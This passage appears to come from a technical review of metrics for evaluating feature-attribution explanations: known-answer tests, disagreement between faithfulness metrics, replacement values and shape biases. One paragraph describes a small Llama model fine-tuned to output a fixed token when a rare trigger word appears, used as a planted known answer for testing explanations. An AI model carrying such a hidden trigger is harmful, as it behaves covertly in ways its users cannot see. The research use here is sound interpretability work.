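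Tests with known answers can catch mistakes that would otherwise be hard to diagnose. In one test, some features add the same amount to the score of every class and so cannot affect the predicted probabilities. Their correct importance is zero, but DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a widely used software library that applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. With the step corrected, the error was zero.

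### What counts as the known answer

Knowing a model completely does not settle how to divide credit among its features, as the loan model with three features showed. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, one feature changes the weight of another. Suppose salary has a weight of 0.2 for young applicants and 0.6 for old ones, coded as 0 and 1, and an old applicant has a salary of 1. Their rule removes salary first, which takes away the whole output, so salary gets 0.6 and age gets 0. Shapley values average over both orders and give salary 0.4 and age 0.2. The test counts the Shapley result as an error, although age triples the weight of salary.

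In the test where one feature cancels another, the rule removes the features in the opposite order from the salary example. Gradient-based methods give both features zero in this test, which lowers their score. If the cancellation is complete, using the salary example's order would make zero the correct answer for both.

The table data of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues raise a similar problem. They label each example by whether this sum exceeds 0.6:

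0.5·sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25·sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125·sin(πx₃/2)

At the point (1, 0.5, 0.5), the first term supplies 0.5 of the total and the second about 0.18. But the first sine is at its peak, so lowering x₁ by one step barely changes the sum, while lowering x₂ by one step changes it about 45 times as much. If the trained network behaves the same way, the known answer will rank x₂ far above x₁. A gradient measures nearly the same small-step effect, which probably explains its overlap of 0.98. Integrated Gradients measures how much each input contributes to the output, so its lower score doesn't necessarily mean it explains the network badly.

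Koenen and Wright (2024) argue in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* that gradients are unsuitable as ground truth for methods that divide a model's output among its input features. This supports Haufe and colleagues' proposal to define the problem formally before building a benchmark. A benchmark built without that step can favor whichever method happens to share its definition of importance.

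### Agreement with reference-free metrics

If known-answer tests and reference-free metrics ranked methods alike, the metrics, which take less work, might be enough. The papers provide little evidence on this. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues report no comparison, and Lee and colleagues use infidelity and maximum sensitivity only in tests that have no known answer. Hesse and colleagues found that ignoring the sign of Integrated Gradients lowered its overall score on all three standard networks they tried, which contradicts earlier findings from metrics that delete pixels.

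Their detailed results also allow a comparison between one reference-free score and two scores that use known answers. The reference-free score, the deletion check, is the share of images for which removing the parts named as important changes the predicted species. Of the other two, one measures how many parts the explanation names from a set known to be enough to identify the species, and the other measures the explanation's rank correlation with the effects of single parts.

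A reference-free metric can agree perfectly with one of these known-answer scores and hardly at all with the other. On a vision transformer, the deletion check ranks seven methods in the same order as the first score, but its rank correlation with the second is only 0.04. LIME is excluded because the benchmark defines no part importance for it. The deletion check also matches the first score's order on the other two standard networks, with five methods each. This agreement is partly built in, because naming more parts tends to improve a method's results on both the deletion check and the first score. It also comes from images in which removing parts causes no distribution shift, so it may not hold for metrics that delete pixels from photographs.

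### Whether results carry over to trained models

The main objection to known-answer tests is that results on models built for testing may not hold for models that people use. Lee and colleagues acknowledged this and ran the same tests on networks trained to imitate the hand-built ones. The table shows the average squared error of each method in two tests, where lower is better.

| Method | Cancellation, hand-built | Cancellation, trained | Interaction, hand-built | Interaction, trained |
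|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.089 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.000 | 0.124 |
| LIME, lasso | 0.092 | 0.113 | 0.090 | 0.093 |
| LIME, linear | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.104 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.131 |

The rank correlation between the hand-built and trained results is about 0.5 in both tests. In the interaction test, Input×Gradient drops from a tie for first place to sixth. The rankings agree more closely in tests of the logical operations AND and OR, where the correlation is about 0.8.

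Some of the change may be noise, since many of the differences are smaller than the variation between the five runs. The trained networks also do not behave exactly as intended. In the cancellation test, their squared prediction error was 0.16, larger than the attribution error of five of the seven methods. A method that described such a network perfectly would still be marked wrong wherever the network departed from the design.

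Haufe and colleagues consider known-answer tests most useful for exposing failures, because a single counterexample can refute a general claim about a method. The logic is sound, but a failure on a hand-built network may not matter in practice. Input×Gradient had an error of 3.287 on the hand-built OR network and only 0.066 on the trained ones. For the cancellation test, Lee and colleagues suggest that the hand-built network blocks the gradient at a single point, whereas a trained network spreads the same behaviour over many neurons.

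A test on language models provides evidence in favour of transfer. It used a small Llama model fine-tuned to reply with one fixed token whenever a rare trigger word appeared in the prompt, so a good explanation should point to that word. Five attribution methods ranked in the same order on two versions of the model, with simple token removal first and Integrated Gradients last. However, the scores differed greatly. Token removal scored 1.00 on the version trained more heavily to obey the trigger and 0.08 on the other, where most methods' scores varied by more than their average. The clearest results also came from the less normal model, since the heavily trained version solved only 8% of a set of maths problems, compared with about half for the other.

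The ranking of explanation methods can also differ between networks trained on the same artificial images. In FunnyBirds, Grad-CAM had the best overall score of the methods tested on VGG16, an older image network, but came third on ResNet-50 and fifth on the vision transformer. Integrated Gradients was more consistent, coming first on ResNet-50 and second on the other two. Retraining the same type of network changed the overall score by at most 0.04 in the cases Hesse and colleagues checked, so the larger changes probably reflect the type of network. Since the ranking changes even between networks trained on the same birds, it is unlikely to hold for every network trained on photographs.

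Hesse and colleagues nevertheless think their findings carry over well to real data, because several of them match earlier research. For example, they examined ProtoPNet, which explains its decisions by matching patches of an image to patches from its training data. In 49% of cases, the two patches did not show the same part of a bird. An earlier study had also found that the network's matches often made little sense to human participants. Such agreement suggests that particular weaknesses found this way also appear in real data, but it does not show that a whole ranking of methods carries over.

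Artificial images may also make the task too easy, because the important object is often the most eye-catching one. In a study still under review in March 2026, Clark and colleagues trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs using three training sets. In one, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark; in another, half of each did; and in the third, none did. With all three, attribution methods gave significant importance to watermarks in test images. Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods respond to visual prominence. But a network that has never seen a watermark may actually react to one. The attributions would then describe the model correctly but mislead readers about the task.

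Nobody can test transfer directly on an ordinary trained model, because that would require the missing ground truth. The closest substitute is to plant a known feature in otherwise realistic data. Haufe and colleagues cite a benchmark that adds artificial lesions to real brain scans, and the trigger word does something similar for a language model. Such tests are closer to normal use than tests on hand-built networks, but they can check an explanation only for the behaviour the researchers planted.

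## How far the metrics agree

Researchers can check whether different metrics rank explanations in the same order even on an ordinary trained model, where nobody knows the right explanation. The most detailed evidence comes from four studies published between 2019 and 2024, which cover images, 3D data and tables. Several papers from 2026 add results for language and document models.

### Disagreement between explanations and between metrics

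Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often explanations of the same prediction conflict. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had run into such conflicts at work. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. All but one thought that the importance numbers were not comparable between methods.

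Krishna and colleagues ran the comparison of six attribution methods that Sarpong and Commey cite. Agreement varied widely. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored large patches, while the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, was 0.001. When they asked practitioners how they choose between conflicting explanations, 86% of the answers came from people who described an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or said they had no rule.

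A metric can replace habit as a way of choosing between explanations only if other reasonable metrics rank them the same way. Agreement between metrics is separate from agreement between explanations. Two explanations may have nothing in common, but the conflict is easy to resolve if every metric favors the same one. Metrics may also rank two nearly identical explanations in different orders, because trivial differences decide the ranking.

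### Reliability tests borrowed from psychology

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, were among the first to test the metrics themselves. They reasoned that a metric can give consistent results without measuring the right thing, but cannot measure the right thing without giving consistent results. Psychologists have the same problem with personality tests, so Tomsett and colleagues borrowed their statistics. They treated each image as a judge who ranks the explanation methods, and asked how far the judges agree:

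α = 1 − (observed disagreement between images) / (disagreement expected by chance)

This statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 if a metric ranks the methods identically on every image and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable.

Tomsett and colleagues tested four explanation methods, plus an edge detector that ignores the model, on one image classifier and 10,000 small photographs. They computed one metric, the area over the perturbation curve, twice, replacing the most relevant pixels first and then the least relevant first. The other metric was a faithfulness correlation that replaces one pixel at a time. The highest alpha for any version was 0.48. It fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which ranked near the bottom for most images, and to 0.13 when random colours also replaced the average colour. Alpha never exceeded 0.18 for the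 single-pixel metric.

Alpha can be low even when a metric is sound. If one method explains frogs better and another explains trucks better, a perfect metric would rank them differently on different images. Alpha also depends on the classifier, and *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) tries to raise it by changing how the classifier is trained.

Tomsett and colleagues also asked whether two metrics agree about which images a given method explains well. The table shows the rank correlations across images.

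| Explanation method | Single-pixel metric and most relevant first | Most relevant first and least relevant first | Most relevant first, average and random colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient magnitude | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Edge detector | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.57 |

In the middle column, a large area is good for the version that replaces the most relevant pixels first and bad for the version that replaces the least relevant first. If the correlations use the raw scores, the 0.77 for DeepSHAP means that it tends to do well by one version on the images where it does badly by the other. One possible reason is that some images are easy to disrupt, so the model's score falls whichever pixels are replaced.

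The overall rankings of the methods also conflicted. Input×Gradient and DeepSHAP ranked highest when the most relevant pixels were removed first, whereas the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition (which passes relevance back through the network) ranked highest when the least relevant were removed first. Tomsett and colleagues present these results as an illustration that metrics can be unreliable, and warn against generalising from one model and one dataset.

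### Correlations between 14 metrics

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of metrics in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*. They scored nine explanation methods for images and three dummies: random noise, an edge detector and a fixed blob in the centre of the image. They averaged each score over 2,000 images, then compared how the metrics ranked all 12.

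Stassin and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, the share of competitor pairs that two metrics rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. They call two metrics potentially redundant when the correlation is above 0.9. Twelve competitors form 66 pairs, so a correlation that high allows at most three pairs in opposite orders. A dash in the table means they reported no significant correlation.

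| Pair of metrics | Property | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, VGG-16 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparseness and entropy | Complexity | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Maximum and average sensitivity | Robustness | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Scrambled parameters and changed class | Randomization | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Faithfulness correlation and its single-pixel version | Faithfulness | 0.82 | 0.73 | – |
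| Pixel flipping and selectivity | Faithfulness | – | – | 0.79 |

Pixel flipping is another name for the deletion curve, and selectivity is the same test using patches instead of single pixels. Even these two similar metrics did not agree reliably, and no pair of faithfulness metrics was significantly correlated in all three settings. Metrics for different properties were not significantly correlated either, as one would expect if the properties are distinct.

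The value used to replace pixels also affected how some metrics ranked the methods. Stassin and colleagues recomputed the faithfulness metrics with black, white and two kinds of random pixels. Selectivity ranked the methods similarly each time, with correlations above 0.85. For pixel flipping and one monotonicity metric, some pairs of replacement values produced rankings with correlations below 0.2. Two papers that apply pixel flipping to the same methods and images may therefore reach different conclusions if one uses black pixels and the other uses white.

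The results for the three dummy methods point to a more serious problem. These methods aren't designed to find the pixels that matter for the model's prediction, so a faithfulness metric should rank all three near the bottom, but none did so consistently. On ResNet-50, random noise ranked well on pixel flipping and selectivity.

### Explanations made worse on purpose

Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, turned to tabular data, such as a lender would use. They combined three methods (DeepSHAP, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients) with four replacement schemes: the median of each feature, a sample of the training data, five cases from the opposite class, and the five most similar cases. Random explanations served as a control. With three repeats, this gave 39 sets of explanations for each neural network, which the researchers ranked by three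 metrics:

- PGI, the prediction gap with noise on the top k features.
- Ablation, which disturbs features in order of importance and records how much the model's accuracy suffers.
- Bottleneck distance, which measures how much the overall shape of one set of explanations differs from the other sets.

Before comparing the metrics on real data, Barr and colleagues created explanations of known relative quality. They took a logistic regression, where a feature's contribution is its value times its weight, and shuffled a growing fraction of the explanations so that they were matched to the wrong cases. Only the ablation score worsened steadily as the fraction grew. Bottleneck distance changed little until half of the explanations were wrong, and PGI moved up and down.

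PGI may have failed because it measures how sensitive the model is to a small change in a feature, rather than how much the feature's value contributed to the prediction. Suppose the model's weights are 2 and 1, and two applicants have the feature values (1, 5) and (5, 1). The largest contribution comes from the second feature for the first applicant (5 against 2) and from the first feature for the second applicant (10 against 1). Adding 0.1 to the feature each explanation names moves the log-odds by 0.1 and 0.2, an average of 0.15. If the two explanations are swapped, the movements are 0.2 and 0.1, which also average 0.15. PGI uses probabilities, so the steepness of the S-shaped curve can still shift the score, but the change in log-odds from noise of a fixed size does not depend on the feature's value.

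On the real datasets, the three metrics correlated weakly, whichever rank correlation the researchers used. This is partly to be expected, because bottleneck distance isn't designed to measure faithfulness. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that if most candidates are bad, it will probably select a bad one.

PGI's ranking could also change with k. In a comparison of replacement schemes for Integrated Gradients on a dataset of spam emails, the opposite-class scheme ranked first when k was at most 11, the training sample from 12 to 41, and the median above that. The theory does not determine which k to use.

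### The largest comparison

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, a benchmark much larger than the earlier studies. It applies 17 explanation methods to images, 3D medical scans and point clouds (objects described by points in space), with three datasets and three models for each type of data. It scores the results with 20 metrics, of which 11 measure faithfulness, six robustness and three complexity. Not every method works on every model, which leaves 7,560 combinations.

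Klein and colleagues asked whether the metrics for one property give a method similar ranks. They used Levene's test to check whether the ranks varied significantly less than random ranks would. On images, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP, DeepLIFT SHAP and Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many reference inputs. For occlusion, Input×Gradient, DeepLIFT and the heatmap method ScoreCAM, they agreed in only about 27% of cases, which is modest because the test would find agreement in about 10% of cases if the ranks were random.

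Metrics may also agree on a method because it is clearly bad. Nine of the 11 faithfulness metrics rank Kernel SHAP 13th or lower on images. The choice of metric matters most for methods nearer the middle of the ranking, where an evaluator is more likely to need help.

The published ranks also show which faithfulness metrics rank methods similarly. The correlations below are calculated from the ranks of 17 methods on medical scans and 14 on point clouds, where rank 1 is always best. ROAD (remove and debias) is another metric that removes features.

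| Pair of faithfulness metrics | Medical scans | Point clouds |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping and deletion | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Insertion and deletion | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| ROAD and deletion | 0.36 | −0.38 |
| Infidelity and deletion | 0.33 | −0.56 |
| Sufficiency and deletion | 0.54 | −0.79 |

Pixel flipping and deletion are nearly the same metric, and they are the only pair that correlates strongly on both types of data. The correlations between other pairs change so much that a cluster found on one type of data would be a poor guide to the other.

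The correlations also depend on which methods are compared. On point clouds, three methods that use the network's attention weights rank highest under ROAD and lowest under deletion. Excluding them raises the correlation between ROAD and deletion from −0.38 to 0.25.

One agreement is probably spurious. On medical scans, faithfulness correlation, its single-feature version and a monotonicity metric produce the same ranking of all 17 methods. But 13 of the methods rank almost exactly in the order the table lists them, as would happen if they had tied and software had broken the ties by position. On point clouds, the correlation between the first two metrics is only 0.13.

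Klein and colleagues report how much the metrics disagree. They rank the methods separately on each metric, then give the mean, median and standard deviation of the ranks for each property. On point clouds, for example, DeepLIFT SHAP and raw attention have almost the same mean rank for faithfulness, 8.2 and 8.0 out of 14, but their standard deviations are 2.2 and 5.4. DeepLIFT SHAP is mediocre on most metrics, while raw attention is in the top three on five metrics and in 11th place or lower on the other six.

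The two methods have similar mean scores, and only the spread across metrics shows that they differ. The spread doesn't show which metrics are reliable, however, and the mean still counts near-duplicates such as pixel flipping and deletion as if they were independent.

### Results from 2026

*DocXEval* (2026), which compares explanation methods for models that read documents as both text and images, partly revises this picture. It reports strong correlations among five faithfulness metrics: the area over the perturbation curve, the area between two such curves, faithfulness correlation, its single-feature version, and sufficiency. Infidelity and one monotonicity metric did not correlate with the rest. Stassin and colleagues had already found the link between faithfulness correlation and its single-feature version on ImageNet. Sufficiency's agreement with the other four is more surprising,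 because it conflicted with deletion on LATEC's point clouds.

The replacement procedure still affects results in language models. *ICE* (2026) compares deleting words with another way of removing them. Deletion gave higher faithfulness estimates on short film reviews but, for most models, lower estimates on long reviews.

For explanations written in prose, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two pass-or-fail faithfulness metrics to four language models answering commonsense questions. The metrics disagreed on 48% of the explanations on average (range 36% to 54%), close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

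On average, 104 explanations per model passed only the first metric and 46 passed only the second. Some of this disagreement could arise because one metric is stricter, but strictness alone cannot explain it, since the stricter metric would then never pass an explanation that the other failed.

*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reports much better agreement for chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. The researchers intervene on this reasoning and measure the effect on the answer in three ways. Correlations between the measures were at least 0.67 for every kind of intervention, and two of the measures ranked the outputs almost identically. But those two are the change in a probability and the change in its logarithm, computed from the same intervention. Their agreement shows that the choice of scale matters little, but not whether a different intervention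 would give the same ranking.

### What a correlation can show

A low correlation may simply be noise. If a metric gives different rankings when one repeats it with new random draws, it cannot agree closely with anything else. Psychologists use a formula for this:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of metric 1 × reliability of metric 2)

A metric's reliability is its correlation with itself when it is repeated. If two metrics have reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, the correlation between them would be only about 0.45 even if they measured exactly the same thing. Repeating each metric on the same explanations would help determine whether low reliability is the reason the metrics agree weakly.

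Averaging over thousands of images reduces such noise, but not the uncertainty that comes from comparing only a few explanation methods. With the 12 methods that Stassin and colleagues compared, two unrelated metrics would have a Kendall correlation above 0.4 or below −0.4 about one time in 15. Comparing more methods would make chance correlations of this size rarer.

Noise weakens correlations but does not systematically reverse them, so the −0.79 correlation between sufficiency and deletion on point clouds probably has another cause. The two metrics may measure different things, as one would expect if Shanklin and colleagues are right that faithfulness is incompletely specified. If so, the disagreement should recur on new data of the same kind. It should also shrink on a model whose features make separate, additive contributions, because the features whose removal changes that model's output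 most are also the ones that contribute most on their own.

A faulty metric would instead fail in cases where the metrics' targets do not differ. For example, a metric that ranks random noise above real explanation methods fails under any definition of faithfulness, provided that those methods do better than chance on the model in question. The shuffling test of Barr and colleagues is harder to interpret, because PGI could fail it by measuring sensitivity instead of contribution.

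*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares five standard metrics with a new one that builds a predictor from the explanation and tests it on unseen data. The paper notes that a low correlation could come from the new scoring formula or the new way of testing, and that its design cannot separate these two causes. An experiment that changed only one of the two at a time could separate them.

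The same approach can test whether two metrics correlate highly because they are computed in similar ways. Metrics that delete the same pixels and fill them with the same colour will be affected by the same artefacts, whether or not they measure faithfulness. When Tomsett and colleagues changed only the fill colour, the correlation between two versions of the same metric fell to between 0.57 and 0.77. Agreement is better evidence when the metrics alter the input in different ways, or when one of them does not alter it at all. Even then, both may share a mistaken assumption. LATEC's complexity metrics agreed almost everywhere, but Klein and colleagues doubt that they capture what people find simple.

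## Whether metrics favour explanations of a particular kind

Metrics that agree can still mislead if they all favour one kind of explanation for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. This often happens because the metric and an explanation method perform nearly the same calculation. Replacement values, unfamiliar inputs and the shape of an explanation can also bias a ranking.

### Metrics that resemble the methods they judge

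Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, observe that many researchers introduced metrics as by-products of their own explanation methods, to demonstrate those methods' advantages. But a metric can favour a method even if the metric's inventor had no stake in the result. The loan model with three features (a salary, a guarantor interchangeable with it, and a clean payment record) is a simple example. Occlusion gives these features scores of 0, 0 and 0.2, while their Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2.

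| Features removed | Observed drop | Predicted by occlusion | Predicted by Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Guarantor | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Payment record | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Salary and guarantor | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Salary and payment record | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Guarantor and payment record | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Infidelity is the mean squared error of these predictions. Over single removals, it is 0 for occlusion and 0.06 for Shapley values. Occlusion does better here because it obtains its numbers by removing one feature at a time, exactly as the metric does. Over pairs, the infidelity is 0.12 for occlusion and 0.06 for Shapley values, so the order reverses. If the evaluator mixes the two kinds of removal, occlusion does better whenever more than half of the removals are single, but nothing in the model determines what the mixture should be.

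Ju and colleagues warned in 2021 that judging attribution methods by their scores on a metric is one of several "logic traps" in evaluation. According to the summary in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (Manna and Sett, 2024), such a test mainly measures how similar the metric is to the explanation method, and it treats the metric as the ground truth. Manna and Sett cite M4, a benchmark whose creators acknowledged that LIME works much like metrics that alter features in order of importance, which may skew the comparison.

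A metric's similarity to an explanation method does not by itself make the result wrong. Someone who wants to know what would happen if the applicant lost her guarantor is asking about a single removal, and occlusion should rank first on that question. That ranking does not show that occlusion is more faithful in general.

One way to avoid favouring a particular kind of explanation is to use a metric that works differently from every method in the comparison. This is difficult because most attribution methods alter the input or take gradients, and most metrics alter the input too. AXE doesn't alter inputs, but it favours features that predict the output, whether or not the model uses them.

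### Replacement values

A metric that removes features also has to put something in their place. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) shows that the choice of replacement alone can determine which method scores best, even for a linear model. The paper proves that Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE all achieve the best possible deletion score when the replacement value is zero. If the evaluator instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature, plain gradients and SmoothGrad score best.

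A linear model with two features, whose weights are 0.5 and 1 and whose values are 4 and 1, shows why a metric can favour one kind of explanation. Setting each feature to zero lowers the score by 2 and 1 respectively, which ranks the first feature higher. Adding noise that averages 0.5 to each feature changes the score by 0.25 and 0.5, which ranks the second higher. Zeroing a feature changes the score by its weight times its value, which is what Input×Gradient calculates, while the effect of the noise depends only on the weight, which is the gradient.

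The result for noise seems to need a sign convention, because positive noise on a feature with a positive weight raises the score instead of lowering it. But the results do depend on the replacement value, and Han and colleagues found the same division between methods in a trained network that predicts life expectancy.

Picard and colleagues then tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 image classifier with 11 replacement schemes. Some added noise, some used a single value such as zero or the mean, and others shuffled or averaged nearby pixels or preserved part of the image's frequency spectrum. The deletion ranking changed greatly from one scheme to another, as it did with a vision transformer. An earlier group had proposed a combined score to make the rankings consistent, but it did not fully do so when Picard and colleagues added more methods and schemes.

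Insertion gave much steadier rankings, but about 80% of its score came from images that were out-of-distribution for the network. Insertion starts from an image that contains only replacement content, so a method scores well if the first pixels it restores quickly make the image resemble the network's training data. This is true under most replacement schemes, which would explain why the rankings agree. Most of the deletion score, by contrast, came from images that were still close to normal.

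A good replacement value should remove information and keep the image familiar to the network. Picard and colleagues measured information removal by the drop in the network's output scores, and familiarity by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. None of the existing schemes did well on both measures.

Filling the gap with realistic generated content does not solve the problem. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow. If an evaluator deletes the snow, an image generator will probably paint in more snow, so the evidence remains. If the evaluator deletes the dog, the generator may replace it with snow, which adds evidence. An explanation that correctly identifies the snow would then get a poor score.

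Picard and colleagues therefore build a separate replacement image for each network. They start from an image with a natural frequency spectrum and adjust it until the input to the network's last layer is close to zero, so that the image contains almost no evidence for any class. The result is different for every network and often looks nothing like a blank image to a person. Picard and colleagues also tested common replacements such as grey or black, which look blank to people, and most of them led the network to predict some class with confidence.

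The new replacement removes more information while staying closer to the training data, but it is still a compromise between the two. The optimisation may also not find the best image. More importantly, a better replacement value is a reason to expect better rankings, but Picard and colleagues had no known answers to check whether the rankings improved.

### Inputs the model has never seen

Text models have the same difficulty with missing words. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) found that the language model RoBERTa, fine-tuned in the ordinary way for classification, did worse on fully masked texts than a rule that always picks the most common class. A model's reaction to a partly masked text may therefore reflect confusion as well as the loss of an important word, and a metric that relies on this reaction will favour explanations that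 cause the most confusion.

ROAR (remove and retrain) avoids testing a model on unfamiliar gaps, left by removed features, by training a new model on data with similar gaps. The evaluator explains every example in the dataset, removes the features that each explanation ranks highest, trains the new model on the altered data and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls further than it does after random removal, the explanation method has found important features.

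But ROAR then measures the retrained model, which may rely on different features from the original. In the loan example, the retrained model learns to use the guarantor once the salary is removed. If the two features are equally informative, accuracy does not fall, and a correct explanation of the original model looks worthless. Hooker and colleagues, who introduced ROAR, acknowledged that it cannot tell an unfaithful explanation from redundant data. A later version recomputes the explanation after each round of removal, so that the guarantor is removed next.

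Madsen and colleagues add that ROAR leaks the correct label. The gaps come from explanations, which differ between classes, so the new model may learn to predict the label from the position of the gaps. Accuracy then stays high, which counts against the explanation. ROAR can therefore penalise a method for marking different regions in different classes, even though doing so may be faithful to the original model.

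ROAD (remove and debias) was a response to this leak. It leaves the model unchanged and fills each missing pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours, which makes the outline of the gap hard to detect. This takes much less computation than retraining, but the evaluator again relies on one replacement value. As a compromise, F-Fidelity fine-tunes the model so that it adapts to altered inputs. *ICE* objects that this shows whether an explanation would be faithful if the model understood such inputs, whereas an auditor wants to know about the model in use.

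Madsen and colleagues avoid that objection by fine-tuning the model on partly masked text. They leave half of each training batch intact and mask a random share of the words, from none to all, in the other half. On 16 datasets this did not reduce accuracy on ordinary text, although training sometimes became unstable. Evaluators can then mask words in the same model that people will use. A statistical test on the model's internal activity found almost no sign that masked inputs were out of distribution.

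The framework scores an explanation by masking the most important words a few at a time, recomputing the explanation after each step and recording the model's performance. The score is the area between the resulting performance curve and the curve for random masking, so higher is better. The table gives results for short film reviews and for bAbI-2, an artificial reading task.

| Explanation | Film reviews | bAbI-2 |
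|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, unsigned | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Leave-one-out, unsigned | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Beam search | 56.4 | 41.1 |

Leave-one-out is a form of occlusion that replaces one word at a time with a mask. A signed explanation separates words that support the prediction from words that oppose it. Beam search looks for the masking order with the best score.

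Madsen and colleagues conclude that methods based on masking are consistently the most faithful, and say this is expected because these methods take advantage of the model's new ability to handle masked inputs. There is a good case that these methods really are more faithful. Leave-one-out measures how the model's output changes when a word is removed, and in an ordinary model part of that change comes from the input being unfamiliar. Training the model on masked inputs removes that effect, so leave-one-out should become more accurate.

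However, the metric also masks words, so methods that mask words have the same advantage that occlusion had on the loan model. Beam search's high score is not evidence of better explanations, because beam search optimises the quantity the metric measures. The advantage from masking also varies by dataset. Signed leave-one-out beats signed Integrated Gradients by 20 points on film reviews, but the two are level on bAbI-2. Keeping the sign affects scores more consistently than masking does.

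The published results cannot show whether leave-one-out leads because its explanations are better or because the metric favours it. Madsen and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on a model with ordinary fine-tuning, because they consider the metric invalid there. A better test would keep the model and the explanations but change the metric, for example by replacing words with other words instead of masking them. If leave-one-out kept its lead, it would be hard to attribute that lead to both the method and the original metric using masking.

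### The shape of an explanation

Some metrics favour scattered pixels over compact regions. Klein and colleagues noticed this in LATEC, their comparison of 17 explanation methods, when the complexity metrics contradicted what they saw in the heatmaps. Grad-CAM and similar methods highlight one or two smooth regions, yet the metrics ranked them among the more complex. On images, Grad-CAM's average rank was 12th, and rollout attention, which combines a network's attention weights across layers, averaged close to 16th. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which tends to pick out a few separate pixels, came first on all three complexity metrics.

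Klein and colleagues suspect that the metrics cause this by treating every pixel independently. Shuffling the pixels of a heatmap, for example, does not change its entropy. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels divided into a 7 by 7 grid, one heatmap might give all the importance to a single square of 1,024 pixels, while another might spread it over 500 single pixels scattered across the image.

| Heatmap | Entropy over pixels | Entropy over grid squares |
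|---|---|---|
| One square | 6.93 | 0 |
| 500 scattered pixels | 6.21 | about 3.9 |

A lower complexity score is better, so the specks score better than the square when complexity is calculated over pixels, but worse when it is calculated over the grid. Most people would find the single square simpler. Measuring all methods on the same grid would help, but the evaluator would have to choose its size, and a coarse grid would hide detail that some methods are designed to show. Klein and colleagues recommend developing new complexity metrics or returning to user studies.

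This bias can distort an overall ranking, because a method may look simple by leaving out features that matter. Layer-wise relevance propagation ranked 11th or lower on ten of LATEC's 11 faithfulness metrics for images, and Klein and colleagues suggest that it omits important features. Averaging complexity and faithfulness scores would offset part of the penalty for that omission, because leaving features out also improves the complexity score.

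Deletion can also favour scattered pixels. Wang and Wang tested a VGG-16 network on ImageNet photographs masked in two orders, one following Grad-CAM and the other random. The random order reduced accuracy faster, so it scored as the better explanation. This is probably because random masking puts specks over the whole picture and disrupts every texture, while Grad-CAM's order first blanks out one region and leaves the rest intact. Stassin and colleagues saw random noise do well on deletion metrics with another network, so the effect is probably not specific to VGG-16.

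A fairer control would match the explanation's shape. An evaluator could compare the region Grad-CAM highlights with a randomly placed region of the same size and outline, and compare the pixels marked by a pixel-level method with random single pixels. Each method would then have to outperform a control that does similar damage to the image.

Robustness metrics have a different preference, for explanations that barely change. A constant explanation gets a perfect score, as Yeh and colleagues pointed out, but nobody is likely to submit one. A subtler problem is that any method can improve its score by moving part of the way towards a constant. Suppose someone averages an attribution φ with a fixed list of numbers c:

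φ′(x) = ½ φ(x) + ½ c

φ′(y) − φ′(x) = ½ (φ(y) − φ(x))

The new attribution contains no new information about the model, but its maximum sensitivity is exactly half the original's. For the gradient in the loan model, it falls from 0.85 to 0.42. Measuring the percentage change does not prevent the drop. If c is (1, 1, 1), the largest change in the gradient falls from 134% of its length to 38%.

Real methods do something similar whenever they average over many inputs or give most of the credit to features that are usually important. Whether this is a fault depends on the model. If the model behaves almost the same way on nearby inputs, the explanations for those inputs should also be similar, and large differences between them are noise.

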